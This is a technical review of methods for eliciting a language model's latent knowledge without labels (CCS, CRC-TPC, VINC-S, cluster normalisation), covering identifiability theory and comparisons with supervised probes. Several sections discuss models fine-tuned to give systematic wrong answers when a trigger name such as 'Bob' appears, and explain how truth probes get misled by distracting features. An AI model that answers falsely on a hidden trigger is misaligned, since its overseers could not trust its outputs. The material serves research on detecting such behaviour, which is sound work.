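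Burns suggested that a model would have only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and all these beliefs obey the same consistency conditions. Neither side has counted these features, but the experiments show that a probe can find at least one of them instead of truth, so a low loss doesn't show which feature the probe found.

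### Tests on more realistic data

Canavan and colleagues looked for the same problem in settings closer to real use. They took school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and randomly chose one solution to modify. They had a character in the prompt agree with it, added extra punctuation, or changed its tense. None of these changes was correlated with correctness. With Llama 3.1 8B, performance dropped for the most prominent changes, and the character's agreement was the most prominent of the three.

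They also used distractions that occur naturally. LIAR is a dataset of political statements labeled for factual correctness and political stance, which are uncorrelated. The prompt stated which of the two the method should classify. Most methods found political stance either way, so they did badly when the prompt asked for correctness. On comments from a news site, the methods found toxicity rather than other properties such as sexual explicitness. Wording the question clearly therefore does not make a concept prominent enough for these methods to find it.

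*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, the post that accompanies the paper by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), also describes a test on sequences of computer commands, some safe and some malicious. Safe sequences made up 50%, 99% or 100% of the training set. The unsupervised methods did poorly even with the balanced set, partly because of prominent features such as the length of the answer, and often did worse with the other two.

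The formula for $d_i$ suggests why imbalance and distraction make each other worse. Normalisation subtracts the average of $s_i$, so what counts is its variance. If a share $p$ of the examples is safe, the average is $2p-1$ and the variance is

$$1 - (2p-1)^2 = 4p(1-p)$$

For a balanced set this is 1, and for a set that is 99% safe it is about 0.04. The effect on the method is the same as shrinking $t$ to a fifth of its length, the square root of 0.04. An unrelated concept that varies evenly across the examples then comes first if its length is even slightly more than a fifth of truth's.

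In the last test, Canavan and colleagues mixed the mathematics solutions with political claims about what ought to happen, which have no factual answer. They did this partly because a good method would give such claims middling scores. With Llama 3.1 70B, the methods were often at least as confident about the political claims as about the mathematics. Some unsupervised methods had learned to tell mathematics from politics. A prompting method that repeatedly feeds the model's own answers back to it as examples classified all politically liberal claims as correct. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic and that the sharp contrast between the two kinds of text caused some of the failures.

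These problems also affect methods that use labels. Canavan and colleagues also tested a probe trained with labels on an easy task, comparing numbers, hoping that it would generalize to harder tasks. Like the unsupervised probes, it did markedly worse on the difficult datasets. The failure is particularly dangerous with unsupervised methods because users want them for tasks without labels, where users couldn't detect it.

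### What theory says about recovery without labels

Better methods might solve some of these problems, but others may be impossible to solve from the data alone. Identifiability theory is about telling the two kinds apart. In this theory, concepts are hidden variables that produce the activations, and they are identifiable if every explanation that fits the data equally well gives the same concepts. Differences in order and scale usually don't count, because data can't determine which concept to list first or what units to measure it in.

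Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, collect several classical results in this form. The simplest case is $x = Gc$, where the vector $c$ contains the concepts and the columns of $G$ are their directions. Suppose the concepts are independent and follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and variance one. For two concepts, the probability density is

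$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(c_1^2 + c_2^2)/2}$$

It depends only on the distance from the origin, so it looks the same after any rotation $R$. Since

$$x = Gc = (GR^\top)(Rc)$$

the rotated concepts $Rc$ with the directions $GR^\top$ explain the activations exactly as well as the original ones. If $c_1$ is truth and $c_2$ is length, then $(c_1+c_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(c_1-c_2)/\sqrt2$ are also two independent normal variables. No method can tell from the activations which pair is right, however much data it has.

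Yes-no concepts are easier to separate because they are not normally distributed. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be independent and equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated but not independent. Whenever the sum is 2 or −2, the difference is 0, and whenever the sum is 0, the difference is 2 or −2. A method that looks for independent variables can therefore distinguish the concepts from their sum and difference. Principal components and the contrastive eigenproblems cannot, because they use only variances and covariances, and the variables in each pair are uncorrelated and have equal variance. These methods therefore fail on concepts of equal length even though the data contain enough information to separate them.

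Squires and Ravikumar give the general result, which dates from 1994. The concepts are identifiable if they are independent, at most one is normally distributed, and the activations are a linear function of them that loses no information. Squires and Ravikumar state that only the order of the concepts remains undetermined, but the sign must be undetermined too, because reversing a concept leaves it independent of the others with the same variance. The result therefore also leaves open which end of a concept means "true". Linearity is essential, since independence alone identifies nothing useful if the activations can be an arbitrary function of the concepts. The result also does not apply to correlated concepts, because they are not independent.

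Sparsity can also make concepts identifiable, even when they are correlated. Suppose there are more concepts than entries in an activation, but at most $k$ are active at once. The *spark* of $G$ is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If the spark is above $2k$, two different combinations of at most $k$ concepts cannot produce the same activation, because subtracting one from the other would give a linear dependence among at most $2k$ columns. Squires and Ravikumar show that the concepts are then identifiable up to order and scale, provided that every set of $k$ concepts occurs together in the data, even if some sets are much more common than others.

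Sparse autoencoders rely on the same idea, but ordinary ones do not enforce the condition on the spark, so the guarantee does not cover them. Squires and Ravikumar cite experiments in which training the same autoencoder on the same data from different random starts produced very different concepts. The guarantee also assumes unlimited data and activations that fit the model exactly. Sparsity is also a better fit for a concept such as "this text is about films", which is absent from most texts, than for truth, which has a value for every statement.

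Rajendran and colleagues use several datasets instead of stronger assumptions about one. They start with a base dataset, such as pictures of all kinds of objects, and add filtered versions, such as pictures of dark red objects. Let $z$ be the hidden representation, $p(z)$ its density in the base dataset, and $\langle a, z\rangle$ the value of a concept with direction $a$. Filtering for the value $b$, with normally distributed errors of variance $\sigma^2$, gives the density

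$$p_e(z) \propto p(z)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{(b - \langle a, z\rangle)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Dividing by the base density removes $p(z)$, and the logarithm of the ratio is

$$\ln\frac{p_e(z)}{p(z)} = -\frac{\langle a,z\rangle^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{b\,\langle a,z\rangle}{\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

Only the filtered concept appears on the right-hand side, so the base distribution can have any shape and the concepts in it can be correlated. The function that produces the data from the hidden representation can be nonlinear, as long as it is smooth and loses no information.

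Their theorem states that $n$ concepts are identifiable, up to order, scale and a shift, from about $n+2$ sufficiently varied datasets, including the base. This number does not depend on the size of the hidden representation. For five concepts in a representation with 1,000 dimensions, seven datasets are typically enough, while most earlier results would require around a thousand. The user does not need to know which concepts each filter involves. But for every pair of concepts, one dataset must filter on the first but not the second, and another on the second but not the first. If every filter for truth also selects for length, the theorem does not apply.

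This is only loosely unsupervised, because someone has to do the filtering. Rajendran and colleagues tested recovery on artificial data with two to four concepts in three to eight dimensions. Averaged over the concepts, the recovered values correlated with the true ones at between 0.86 and 0.98. They did not test recovery on a language model. In their LLaMA experiments, they assumed that the model already represents truth linearly and used labelled answers to find the direction.

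## Methods for separating concepts that vary together

A user can try to keep an unwanted concept out of a probe by balancing the data, normalising the activations differently, changing the objective, or removing the first direction found and searching again. Each method assumes something about the unwanted concept, and the user can check only some of these assumptions without labels.

### Balancing the data

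The two-option questions above had a correlation $r$ between $s_i$ (whether the first option is right) and $h_i$ (whether it is the longer one). Let $p_{++}$ be the share of questions in which the first option is right and longer, $p_{+-}$ the share in which it is right and shorter, and so on. With $\bar s$ and $\bar h$ for the averages, the covariance is

$$p_{++} + p_{--} - p_{+-} - p_{-+} - \bar s\,\bar h$$

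If all four shares are a quarter, both averages are zero and the other terms cancel, so the correlation is zero. If the shares in the data are unequal, weights can make them equal. The table shows this for 1,000 questions with $r = 0.5$.

| First option | Questions | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and longer | 375 | 2/3 | 250 |
| Right and shorter | 125 | 2 | 250 |
| Wrong and longer | 125 | 2 | 250 |
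| Wrong and shorter | 375 | 2/3 | 250 |

Computing these weights requires knowing which option is right, which is what the probe is meant to determine. The user can avoid this by editing the texts, adding a copy of each question in which extra words make the shorter option the longer one. Then $s_i$ stays the same and $h_i$ changes sign, so $s_i h_i$ sums to zero over the original and the copy, whichever option is right. The four versions of each city statement balance truth and polarity in a similar way.

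Both methods require the user to know the unwanted concept in advance, and the second also requires the user to be able to change it without changing anything else. Schouten and Bloem discovered that sentiment was interfering in COPA only by reading examples after the analysis.

Balancing a concept also doesn't make it less prominent, which is why the probes trained by Farquhar and colleagues picked up "Banana" and "Shed" instead of the intended concept, even though the words were balanced from the start. Balancing therefore helps someone who inspects several eigenvectors more than someone who trains a single probe.

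Canavan and colleagues suggest a rough substitute for labels when one class is rare. A weak classifier, such as the model's own zero-shot answers, labels the training set, and the user resamples it until the two predicted classes are the same size. This may change the balance only slightly. If 90% of the examples are safe and the classifier is right 80% of the time on both classes, resampling lowers the share of safe examples only to 83%. Canavan and colleagues also warn that the other problems they studied, such as prominent unwanted features, could distort the rebalancing. If the classifier's mistakes depend on length, for example, resampling can create a correlation between length and safety that the original data did not have.

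### Normalising within clusters

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, proposed a remedy that does not require naming the unwanted concept. It changes only the normalisation step before CCS or CRC-TPC:

1. Average the two activations of each contrast pair.
2. Group these averages into clusters. Laurito and colleagues used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and chooses the number of clusters itself.
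3. Within each cluster, subtract the mean of the "Yes" texts from the "Yes" texts and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same for the "No" texts.
4. Train the probe on the result.

The added words show why this can work. Let $h_i$ be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and write the activations of a pair as

$$\phi(x_i^\pm) = h_i\,g \pm (e + s_i\,t + h_i\,q)$$

The vector $g$ represents the word, $e$ the ending "positive" or "negative", $t$ truth, and $q$ the combination of word and ending that misled the probes. Averaging the two texts in a pair leaves only $h_i g$, so the averages form one cluster for each word. If half the reviews are positive, the mean of the texts ending in "positive" within the "Banana" cluster is $g + e + q$. Subtracting this mean removes $g$, $e$ and $q$. The table shows half the difference within each pair, without dividing by the standard deviation.

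| Review | Word | Normalised over all pairs | Normalised within clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Banana | $t + q$ | $t$ |
| Positive | Shed | $t - q$ | $t$ |
| Negative | Banana | $-t + q$ | $-t$ |
| Negative | Shed | $-t - q$ | $-t$ |

The clusters must contain information about the word, which both texts of a pair share, but they need not contain any about $q$.

Laurito and colleagues tested the method on film reviews with Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, and averaged the results of 50 training runs. They added random words in one experiment and a statement of Alice's opinion in the other. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

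| Method | Random words, ordinary | Random words, clusters | Alice's opinion, ordinary | Alice's opinion, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53 | 77 | 56 | 77 |
| CRC-TPC | 51 | 81 | 68 | 69 |
| Logistic regression, with labels | 94 | – | 85 | – |

Clustering closed more than half of the gap to logistic regression in three of the four comparisons, but it barely helped CRC-TPC with Alice's opinion. Results on five other models with up to 8 billion parameters were mostly similar, except that clustering made the probes worse on Phi-2 in the opinion experiment.

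Part of the remaining gap may come from the evaluation. Laurito and colleagues wanted a probe that works on new kinds of text, so they normalised the test set in the ordinary way, which left $q$ in the test data. This does no harm if $q$ is perpendicular to the probe's direction, but a probe along $t$ gets some answers wrong if $|q^\top t| > \|t\|^2$.

Laurito and colleagues could not test their remedy on the most worrying case from Farquhar and colleagues, in which Alice always answers wrongly about companies, because none of the CCS probes on Mistral-7B learned her rule under ordinary normalisation. The model's own answers did follow hers, and their accuracy on questions about companies fell from 96% to 39%. Laurito and colleagues suspect that Mistral-7B is too small to represent her bias as prominently as the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla did.

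Clustering also did not remove the effect of the prompt's wording. On a dataset of common claims, instructions to read each claim literally and avoid myths raised the accuracy of CCS from 66% to 73% without clustering and from 65% to 74% with it. The wording changes how the model represents truth, so there is no separate concept for normalisation to remove.

### When a cluster contains the answer

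The method fails if the clusters group examples by the concept the user wants to find. Both texts of a film-review pair contain the whole review, so their average could well encode its sentiment. If one cluster held all the positive reviews and another all the negative ones, subtracting the cluster means would remove the truth component, as ordinary normalisation does when every question has the same answer. Dividing by the standard deviation would then amplify the remaining noise. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes pair averages contain no information about the answer. The gains in accuracy suggest that their clusters did not closely match sentiment.

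A partial overlap does partial damage. If the clusters follow $h_i$ and its correlation with $s_i$ is $r$, the average of $s_i$ within a cluster is $r$ or $-r$, and subtraction leaves

$$(s_i - r h_i)\,t, \qquad \text{with variance } (1 - r^2)\,\|t\|^2$$

When the method removes a correlated concept, it also removes variance of truth, and the loss grows with the strength of the correlation. Three quarters of the variance remains at $r = 0.5$, about a third at $r = 0.8$, and none at $r = 1$.

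Very small clusters cause similar damage by chance. Laurito and colleagues allowed clusters of five pairs, and if two answers are equally likely, all five pairs have the same answer in one out of sixteen such clusters on average.

Cluster normalisation also requires the distraction to form clusters. Canavan and colleagues tried the method on Llama 3.1 8B, using mathematics problems in which a professor agrees with one of two solutions. Neither CCS nor CRC-TPC improved appreciably. They do not explain why, but the reason may be that their prompt gives the professor's answer as a number that differs for each problem, so no particular word marks agreement with the first solution. In the earlier tests, "Banana" or "Alice thinks it is positive" appears identically in half of all prompts, which makes it much easier to cluster. Real distractions are probably more like the professor's number, so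 the large gains of 2024 may not carry over, although Canavan and colleagues' result comes from a single dataset.

### Adding paraphrases and labels to the objective

VINC-S changes the objective instead. A team at EleutherAI, an open research group, developed it in 2023 as a successor to CCS and published it in 2024. The name stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. The user writes every statement and its negation in several paraphrases. Let $X_i^+$ hold the activations for the paraphrases of statement $i$ and $X_i^-$ those for its negation, and let $\bar X^+$ and $\bar X^-$ hold the averages over paraphrases, with one row per statement. VINC-S looks for the unit vector $w$ that maximises

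$$w^\top\big[\alpha A_{\text{var}} + \beta A_{\text{inv}} + \gamma A_{\text{neg}} + \sigma A_{\text{sup}}\big]\,w$$

| Term | Matrix | Favours directions along which |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | $\text{Cov}(\bar X^+) + \text{Cov}(\bar X^-)$ | statements differ widely from each other |
| Paraphrase invariance | $-\frac1n\sum_i \big[\text{Cov}(X_i^+) + \text{Cov}(X_i^-)\big]$ | paraphrases have similar values |
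| Negation consistency | $-\text{Cov}(\bar X^+, \bar X^-) - \text{Cov}(\bar X^-, \bar X^+)$ | a statement and its negation have opposite values |
| Supervision (optional) | proportional to $\Delta\Delta^\top$ | true and false labelled statements differ on average |

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the average activations of true and false statements in the labelled set. The solution is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Several earlier methods are special cases. Equal weights on variance and negation consistency give CRC-TPC, negation consistency alone gives DRC, and supervision alone gives the difference between averages.

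The paraphrases could separate truth from another concept. Suppose half the paraphrases of each statement are formal and half are casual, and the vector for formality is twice as long as the one for truth. Formality then averages out of $\bar X^+$ and $\bar X^-$, so it gains nothing from the variance term, and the invariance term penalises it. Truth is the same in every paraphrase, so averaging preserves it and the invariance term does not penalise it. This works without anyone identifying formality as the problem, but only for concepts that paraphrasing changes. A good paraphrase preserves the subject of a statement, its sentiment and Alice's opinion of it.

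EleutherAI tested VINC-S on 12 models fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt and to answer correctly when "Alice" does. The team trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on harder questions with Bob. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, averaged over all layers.

| Method | Score |
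|---|---|
| VINC-S, best settings | 0.648 |
| Difference between averages, with labels | 0.630 |
| CRC-TPC | 0.611 |

The gains are small, and the first figure is the best result from a sweep over many weights. Paraphrase invariance, the new component, helped slightly at most. The variance term helped, although the team had expected little from it because it has no logical justification. Negation consistency made the results worse. The team considers the project's empirical work largely unsuccessful. One limitation is that the probes read activations at the answer token, a position the models had not been trained on during fine-tuning.

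The harm from negation consistency is surprising, because DRC uses only negation consistency and did as well as CCS in Schouten and Bloem's tests. But Schouten and Bloem trained and tested on the same kind of text, whereas EleutherAI tested whether a direction still works when the model has learned to give wrong answers. A direction can reliably assign opposite values to a statement and its negation in one setting and fail in the other.

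Canavan and colleagues later tried a similar mixture, adding a loss for labelled examples of an easy task to the CCS loss. Both this and their ensembles of many probes helped in some cases, but not reliably.

### Searching, removing and searching again

If the first direction represents the wrong concept, a user can remove it and look for the next one. With a unit vector $w_1$ from the first search, every activation becomes

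$$x' = x - (w_1^\top x)\,w_1$$

The data no longer vary along $w_1$, so the next direction found must be perpendicular to it. Repeating this with CRC-TPC gives the principal components in order. Repeating it with CCS is called recursive CCS.

Roger tested recursive CCS in 2023 on GPT-J and UnifiedQA, using only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. When he trained on all the datasets together, accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. For UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. He therefore found at least 20 perpendicular directions with similar accuracy.

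Many perpendicular directions can carry the same concept, so these should not be counted as 20 concepts. Suppose an activation has 100 entries, and each equals $1.4\,s$ plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, where $s$ is +1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. The directions of the 100 entries are perpendicular, and each entry alone predicts truth with 92% accuracy. Removing one leaves 99 that predict truth equally well.

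In this example, it is enough to remove the single direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, along which the average activations of true and false texts differ. This subtracts the mean of the entries from each entry, which cancels $s$ everywhere and leaves only noise. Roger found the same in the two models, where both CCS and supervised probes dropped to about 50% accuracy after he removed the difference between the averages.

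That drop is weaker evidence about language models than it seems. The weights of a least-squares classifier are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $\Delta$ is the difference between the class averages. The weights are therefore zero whenever $\Delta$ is zero, whatever the data. A linear classifier can still beat chance in unusual cases, for instance when a few outliers make the averages equal even though most of the points are separable.

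When concepts overlap, a probe can also find a second direction for truth, even when the model stores truth along a single one. In the earlier example, truth lies along $t = (1, 0)$ and a shared concept along $f = (1, 1)$. The direction that separates true texts from false ones is $n = (1, -1)$. Removing it leaves only $f$, along which the true text has the value $1 + 2a$ and the false text $-1 + 2a$. The true text's value is higher by 2 for any $a$, so a probe along $f$ that compares the two texts of a pair still answers every question correctly, even though $f$ is the direction of a concept unrelated to truth.

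Principal components repeat themselves less, because their values are uncorrelated, not just their directions perpendicular. If two uncorrelated outputs have correlations $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ with truth, then

$$\rho_1^2 + \rho_2^2 \le 1$$

so they cannot both exceed 0.71. Schouten and Bloem's results for Llama-2-7b fit this. For the Amazon reviews, the first component of the differences at the answer token had an accuracy of 94%, and the next four had between 47% and 54%. Truth can still be spread over several components. On SNLI, both the first and the third reached 77%.

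A user can check whether two directions represent different concepts by measuring how often they give the same answers, which requires no labels. Two probes for the same concept with accuracies of 92% and 91% must agree on at least 83% of the questions, whereas two unrelated concepts with balanced values agree on about half. But two different balanced concepts with a correlation of 0.8 agree on 90%, so the check is useful only on data in which the suspected concepts are not correlated.

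The redundancy also limits removal as a remedy. If an unwanted concept has 20 directions of its own, removing one of them leaves 19. A user who knows the unwanted concept can do better by removing the difference between its class averages. For length, this requires knowing only which option is longer. If truth and length have perpendicular vectors of length one, half the difference within a pair has the coordinates $(s_i, h_i)$. The difference between the averages for length then points along $(r, 1)$, and removing it leaves the value

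$$\frac{s_i - r h_i}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}$$

For any $r$ below 1, this has the same sign as $s_i$ on every question. Some of the truth component is lost, and little of it would remain if the activations were noisy and the correlation strong. However, the user doesn't need truth labels or balanced data.

### Checking a probe with negated statements

The most recent extension of CCS on this subject is a test for probes. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) start from pairs of a safe and a harmful statement, such as one that praises women as leaders and one that calls them too emotional to lead. In some pairs, one statement is the negation of the other. They add "Yes" and "No" to each statement, which gives four texts per pair, and train a probe with the ordinary CCS loss. Their stated aim is to evaluate the probe's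 consistency, not to improve its accuracy.

Write $a$ and $b$ for the probe's outputs on the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and $c$ and $d$ for those on the harmful one. Rejecting a statement should be like accepting its opposite, so $a$ should be close to $d$ and $b$ close to $c$. The two measures are

$$\text{PC} = \tfrac12\big[(a-d)^2 + (b-c)^2\big]\,\text{sign}(a-c)\,\text{sign}(d-b), \qquad \text{CI} = ac + bd$$

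Polar consistency (PC) should be close to zero, and it is negative when the ending changes which statement the probe scores higher. The contradiction index (CI) is high when the probe accepts both statements. The first row of the table is an example from Sadiekh and colleagues, and the other rows are further illustrations.

| Probe | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
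| Separates the statements | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Almost ignores "not" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rejects every text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the probe's outputs for "Yes" and "No" sum to one for both statements, so the CCS loss is low, although the probe hardly distinguishes a statement from its negation. Both measures reveal this problem, which the CCS loss does not reflect. But a probe that rejects every text gets a perfect score on both measures, so they are informative only alongside the CCS loss or accuracy.

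Sadiekh and colleagues applied the test to 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. CCS separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of the layers in models with at least 2 billion parameters, and in 1.6% of the layers in smaller models. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed PC by 0.27 and CI by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.03 and 0.07 for switching between negated and rephrased pairs. The probes therefore respond to the meaning of the negation and not just to an extra word. These averages cover only results with at least 62.5% accuracy, and selecting them required labels.

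The negated pairs are a good example of balancing. The word "not" appears in 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones, so a probe that detected only that word could barely tell the two apart. But the design does not balance truth and harmfulness. The safe statement in a pair is usually also the true one and the socially acceptable one. A probe for any of these three concepts would get much the same scores, so the results do not show which of them the models represent.

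## How the results compare with supervised linear probes

Supervised probes usually beat unsupervised ones when both work on the same kind of text and the labels are correct. The gap was about twelve points in the original CCS experiments and seven for the best multiclass CCS setting. These gaps are not due only to the labels, because the probes often differ in other ways.

### What has to match

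For a fair comparison, both probes need activations from the same model, layer and token position, the same training examples, and test examples not used to train either one. Choosing a layer by its accuracy uses labels, so the layer should be chosen by the same rule for both probes.

CCS and CRC-TPC use contrast pairs and read activations at the answer token, after the model has processed a proposed answer, whereas an ordinary supervised probe reads them at the end of the question, before any answer appears. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, point out that the two are not directly comparable. They therefore also trained supervised probes on contrast pairs, concatenating the two activations of each pair, as Burns and colleagues had done.

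Even this match is inexact. A probe on the joined activations has separate weights for each half and computes

$$\theta_1^\top\tilde\phi(x^+) + \theta_2^\top\tilde\phi(x^-)$$

CCS classifies by the sign of $\theta^\top(\tilde\phi(x^+) - \tilde\phi(x^-))$, which is the special case $\theta_2 = -\theta_1$. So the supervised probe is trained on labels and also has twice as many weights. Logistic regression on the differences alone would come closer to isolating the effect of the labels.

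Some results have no supervised baseline at all, including Schouten and Bloem's plots for the four versions of each sentence about cities.

### From Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones

Mallen and colleagues used models that, like those in the VINC-S tests, answer correctly for "Alice" and make systematic errors for "Bob". They fine-tuned eight base models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, on twelve yes-no datasets, one dataset at a time. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

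The main test imitates a situation in which people can check only easy questions. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They scored each probe by the same ranking probability as in the VINC-S tests, called AUROC, and converted this to the share of a gap that the probe recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

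The floor is 0.53, the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts. The ceiling is 0.87, the score of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts and tested on her hard questions. The table gives averages over models and datasets.

| Probe | Activations | Labels | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | end of question | yes | 68% |
| Difference between averages | end of question | yes | 69% |
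| Logistic regression | contrast pairs | yes | 75% |
| Difference between averages | contrast pairs | yes | 72% |
| CCS | contrast pairs | only for the sign | 54% |
| CRC-TPC | contrast pairs | only for the sign | 54% |
| CCS, trained on all examples | contrast pairs | only for the sign | 15% |
| CRC-TPC, trained on all examples | contrast pairs | only for the sign | 36% |

Logistic regression beats CCS by 21 points when both use the same contrast pairs, but by only 14 when logistic regression is applied at the end of the question. The second comparison understates the gap by a third because the two methods use different inputs.

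The results in the last two rows are worse for unsupervised probing. Because CCS needs no labels, a user can train it directly on the hard, untrusted examples, the use that motivated the method. Training on those examples made both label-free methods perform much worse, and Mallen and colleagues conclude that neither "benefit[s] directly from being unsupervised".

The wording of the prompts changes this result. When Mallen and colleagues used a mixture of ten or more differently worded templates on Mistral 7B, CCS recovered nothing and CRC-TPC 6%, while logistic regression on contrast pairs still recovered 83%. When every template ended with the same question about whether the statement is factually correct, CRC-TPC recovered 64% after training on Alice's easy questions and 67% after training on all examples, so training on all examples did help slightly in this one setting, for this one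 model.

These models date from 2023 or earlier, and fine-tuning on two names is an artificial way to make a model give wrong answers. But the comparison is one of the few that use the same contrast pairs and the same shift between training and testing for both supervised and unsupervised probes.

### Matching groups to names

Scoring an unsupervised probe also requires matching its unnamed groups or directions to the labels. If the method puts text $i$ in group $c_i$ and its label is $y_i$, the usual score is the accuracy under the best matching $\pi$:

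$$\max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\pi(c_i) = y_i\big]$$

A binary output has two possible matchings and an output with $K$ values has $K!$. With several variables, the user also has to decide which direction represents which variable. Matching $M$ binary variables to $M$ out of $D$ candidate directions, each of which can point either way, gives

$$\frac{D!}{(D-M)!}\; 2^M$$

possibilities. The table shows how many bits of information the labels can pass to the method in this way.

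| Output | Matchings | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One binary variable | 2 | 1 |
| One variable with four values | 24 | 4.6 |
| One variable with seven values | 5,040 | 12.3 |
| Two binary variables, two directions | 8 | 3 |
| Two binary variables, ten directions | 360 | 8.5 |

Taking the best matching on the test set inflates the score. Suppose a probe guesses at random on $n$ examples, half of them true. Its accuracy has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, and choosing the better sign turns every result below 50% into one above it. The expected accuracy becomes approximately

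$$\frac12 + \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{0.5}{\sqrt n} \approx 0.5 + \frac{0.4}{\sqrt n}$$

With 100 examples, this is 54%. Choosing among many directions raises it further. The next table shows by how much, for independent random directions and the same 100 examples. Its last row uses the number of directions that Cornet and colleagues extracted from each model.

| Directions to choose from | Expected accuracy of the best |
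|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 6,144 | 69% |

With 1,000 examples, the last figure falls to about 56%. The same happens when a concept has more values. If a method randomly sorts 100 texts into four equal groups, and the four labels are equally common, choosing the best of the 24 ways to match groups to labels raises the expected accuracy from 25% to about 33%.

Random guesses fall back to 50% accuracy, or 25% with four values, when tested on examples not used in the matching. But random directions in real activations often carry some information about the concept, as Roger found. Mallen and colleagues therefore also used Alice's easy questions to choose the sign of random directions, then tested those directions on Bob's hard questions. They found that directions that separated true from false reasonably well were "somewhat common".

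### What the sign is worth in practice

In *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way*, Scoville, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of choosing the sign without test labels. Their method, Glia, replaces the linear CCS probe with small neural networks, rewrites the answers as descriptive phrases, and keeps the most confident of nine probes. They evaluated it on 56 yes-no tasks, two on the sentiment of reviews and the rest on contracts and legal problems.

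In one version, they set the sign of each probe with the test labels. In the other, they first trained the probe briefly to output 0 for the activation of one answer, such as "negative", and 1 for that of the other. This makes the probe more likely to keep that orientation during the label-free training. The prompts for the legal tasks included six labelled examples, which this version also used. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged over the three groups of tasks.

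| Model | Sign from test labels | Sign without test labels | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 92.3 | 92.2 | 96.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 89.1 | 85.2 | 96.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 84.5 | 74.2 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 84.7 | 78.9 | 96.8 |
| DeBERTa | 72.4 | 67.3 | 92.2 |

The sign makes little difference on sentiment, where the two versions differ by at most 0.2 points for every model. The losses come from the legal tasks, the largest being 27 points for Llama 3 8B on the legal problems. Supplying the sign, which is a single bit per task, can therefore improve the results a lot when the method can't reliably determine it.

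The table does not completely isolate the effect of that bit. On the legal problems, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored eight points higher without test labels, which would be hard to explain if the versions used identical probes. The initial training evidently changed the probes as well as their signs.

The supervised column is also only a rough guide. Scoville and colleagues trained the supervised probes on half of the test set and scored them on the other half, but they mostly trained and scored the label-free probes on the same texts. They describe the supervised scores as a rough estimate of the best possible performance.

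### Four measures of a concept subspace

Accuracy shows whether a direction carries a concept, but not whether the concept is also present elsewhere or whether the direction carries other concepts. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) propose four measures that together test all three properties. They split each activation into the part inside a subspace and the part outside it, and train classifiers on each part to predict the target concept and a second concept.

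| Measure | Definition | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | accuracy for the target concept inside the subspace | high |
| Leakage | accuracy for the target concept outside it | low |
| Purity | error rate for the other concept inside it | high |
| Interference | error rate for the other concept outside it | low |

Retention at best equals the accuracy on the whole activation. Leakage at best equals the accuracy of always predicting the most common value, which means nothing about the concept remains outside.

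The table uses a hypothetical activation $(s, h)$, where $s = \pm1$ and $h = \pm1$ are the values of two balanced yes-no concepts, truth and length. It evaluates several directions as one-dimensional subspaces for truth, using the best threshold along each. Figures are percentages, and the concepts are uncorrelated except in the last row.

| Direction | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
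|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$, truth | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| $(2, 1)$, tilted towards length | 100 | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| $(1, 1)$, equal mixture | 75 | 75 | 25 | 25 |
| $(0, 1)$, length | 50 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| $(1, 0)$, concepts with correlation 0.5 | 100 | 75 | 25 | 0 |

The tilted direction is 27 degrees from the truth direction, yet it classifies every statement correctly because $2s + h$ always has the same sign as $s$. The tilt therefore shows up in leakage and purity but not in accuracy.

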